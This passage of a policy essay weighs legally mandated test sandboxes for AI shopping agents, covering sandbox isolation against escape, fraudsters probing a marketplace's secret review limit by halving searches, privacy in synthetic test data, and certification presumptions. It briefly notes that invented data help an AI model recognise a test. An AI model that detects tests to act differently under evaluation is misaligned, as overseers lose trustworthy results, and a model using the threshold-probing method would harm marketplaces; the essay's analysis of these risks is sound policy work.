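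As a compromise, the platform could host the sandbox on separate machines that hold no real accounts or passwords, and the developer could block every connection except the one to the sandbox. The law could leave that choice to the platform and require prompt reports of problems, as the European Commission's regulation already does when someone misuses an exchange's systems or gets in without permission. The risk of escape therefore affects how a platform should comply more than whether it should have to provide a sandbox. But it is a good reason to exempt small platforms that would struggle to secure a second system.

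### Rehearsing a fraud

Suppose a marketplace sends any new customer's order above a secret limit to a human reviewer, and a fraudster with stolen cards wants to know the limit. If the limit is a whole number of dollars between $1 and $1,024, the fraudster can find it in 10 orders by halving the range each time. On the live marketplace, the fraudster may lose an account and a stolen card each time an order goes to review, and the fraud team can spot the pattern of attempts. In a sandbox that copies the rule exactly, the fraudster can run the same search in a few seconds without those risks. Real fraud checks weigh many signals at once, so finding their limits would take longer, but a program can keep trying for hours.

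An honest developer doesn't need to know the limit to test what an agent does when the marketplace holds an order. The developer of the printer agent, for example, needs to make sure it waits and doesn't buy a second printer. A sandbox can offer a command that puts any order on hold, just as Stripe's test cards produce a declined payment without revealing why a bank would decline a real one.

European exchanges already work under a similar compromise. The European Commission's regulation requires them to publish their policies on matters such as trading limits and cancelled orders, but not the exact number of orders per second they allow or the precise settings of their circuit breakers.

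This weakens one of the better arguments for a duty on platforms, which is that only the marketplace can reproduce its own fraud checks. Letting strangers experiment with those checks would be unwise, and a law that required an exact copy of the marketplace, including the checks, would probably do more harm than good. The marketplace could still help developers by telling them how long a typical review takes and roughly what share of honest orders it holds, which would reveal little about how the checks work.

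Checking who is testing also helps. Banks only have to open their test facilities to firms that hold a licence or have applied for one. A firm has to identify itself with a digital certificate to use a bank's live interface. The FCA's *Common and secure open standards of communication* (2021), the UK version of the European rules, describes one kind, which an independent body issues after verifying the firm's name, company number and main place of business. The issuer must revoke the certificate if the firm stops being authorised.

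The AI AGENT Act might require much less vetting. The June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office would let the FTC accept registrations in which providers vouch for themselves, and would allow up to 180 days to evaluate each one. If Congress added a test environment and opened it to every registered provider, a fraudster could practise there for almost six months before anyone examined the registration.

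Strict checks have drawbacks too, as Tink found when it tried to register with European banks. It would make sense for a marketplace to let anyone test orders, refunds and error messages without registering, as Stripe does. The marketplace could then verify the identity of anyone who wants to use the parts that reveal how it detects abuse.

Market manipulators could also rehearse in test environments, for example by checking whether a burst of fake orders would move a share price. But they would have the same trouble as honest firms, because a replay would show no effect and the simulators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested would exaggerate the effect. A manipulation planned with one of those simulators would probably move the live price less than expected.

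### Real customers in test data

The most realistic data for testing a shopping agent would be real orders, but these reveal where people live, what they buy and sometimes what illnesses they have. An agent under test might also copy the data outside the sandbox, where it would remain even after the sandbox was deleted.

The FCA's wording suggests that the ban on sharing sensitive information through a bank's test facility covers what testers enter as well as what the bank supplies. A firm therefore shouldn't upload its own customers' details for testing. Banks have to invent customers or change real records until they no longer reveal anything sensitive.

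Synthetic data (invented records) can match real records on every simple count and still leave out unusual combinations. Suppose 2% of a marketplace's customers have their invoices sent to a different address and 1% are exempt from sales tax. Most of the exempt customers are schools whose head office pays the bills, so 0.8% of all customers belong to both groups. A simple program that invents each detail separately would put only 0.02% (2% × 1%) in both.

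| | Real data | Simple synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a separate invoice address | 2% | 2% |
| Tax-exempt customers | 1% | 1% |
| Customers with both | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Chance of meeting at least one with both in 300 test purchases | 91% | 6% |

If the printer agent charges tax by mistake only when a customer has both, a developer using the synthetic data would very likely miss the error. A better program would copy the combinations too. But the more faithfully it copies rare ones, the more likely it is to reproduce a real person's data, such as that of the only customer in a village who orders a particular medical device.

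Invented data also make it easier for an AI model to recognise a test.

The marketplace could avoid this problem by running the agent on real records itself and giving the developer only the scores, so the developer would never see a customer's address. But the developer would have to give the marketplace its unreleased agent, and Meta, for example, would probably not want to give one to Amazon. The scores also wouldn't show what the agent did wrong. An independent laboratory could hold both the agent and the records, but it would need very good security.

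Developers may not be able to rely on their own records either. Under the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, an agent could use customers' data only as reasonably necessary for the service they asked for, and customers could not waive that protection. A provider might argue that testing the next version is part of the service. If the FTC disagreed, the provider would need to test with data that nobody could reasonably link to a particular person.

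Privacy concerns justify a less realistic sandbox, but they don't justify having none. Many tests, including the one for the lost confirmation, need no personal data. For the others, a marketplace could publish a list of unusual combinations, such as tax-exempt customers with a separate invoice address, and invent a few dozen customers for each. This wouldn't reveal anyone's orders, and it would work better than a random sample, which might not include those combinations.

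### What a pass is worth

An agent that has passed an official test may look safer than it is, even when the test checked only whether it could place and cancel an order. An office might then raise the agent's spending limit, or a developer might cite the result as a reason to refuse a refund.

A firm would gain little from such an argument under European financial rules. The European Commission's regulation does not make passing a test a defence. An exchange can suspend a member at any time, whatever tests the member has passed. It must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, which is roughly what the office would want a marketplace to do about the second printer. ESMA holds investment firms responsible even for algorithms they bought from someone else. As the rules are written, passing lets a firm connect and perhaps gives it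 some evidence that it was careful, but the firm remains liable.

The AI AGENT Act's presumption in favour of certified agents would give more weight to a passing test result, and the FTC would have to consider the certificate in any related case. The FTC could still win by rebutting the presumption with evidence that the agent had broken a duty. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same presumption in the bill as introduced.

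That evidence would be easy to find for the double order. An agent would have to show users its records on request, so the office could produce a log with two orders a minute apart. The presumption would be much harder to rebut if an agent favoured whichever seller replied first, because each purchase would look reasonable on its own.

How much a certificate should count depends on how good the test is, but the legal presumption would be equally strong for a good test or a poor one. Suppose 10 of every 100 agents that apply are unsafe, and the certifier passes all the safe ones. If its test catches eight of the unsafe agents, two of the 92 certified agents are unsafe, or about 2%. If it catches only two, eight of the 98 certified agents are unsafe, or about 8%.

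The draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner includes rules meant to keep certifiers honest. They would have to publish standards at least as strict as the law's duties and assess agents periodically. But the draft doesn't specify how often or require them to run the agent, so an assessment could consist mainly of reading documents. A certifier also couldn't get most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. But three agent providers could each supply a third of that revenue, leaving the certifier entirely dependent on the companies it judges.

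The presumption covers only the law's own duties. It doesn't determine who pays for the second printer, because the bill doesn't say how losses are shared. A provider might still show its certificate to an office that wants a refund, and many offices would probably give up.

These risks don't justify exempting platforms from providing test environments, but they are a reason to limit how much developers gain from passing. The bank rules offer a better model. Under the FCA's text, a UK bank can earn an exemption from providing a fallback, partly through testing. It loses that exemption if its live interface breaks the rules and problems go unresolved for more than two weeks in a row, and it then has at most two months to set up the fallback. An agent's certificate could similarly lapse when the agent's live record gets worse, or as soon as the developer replaces the model that the certifier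 assessed.
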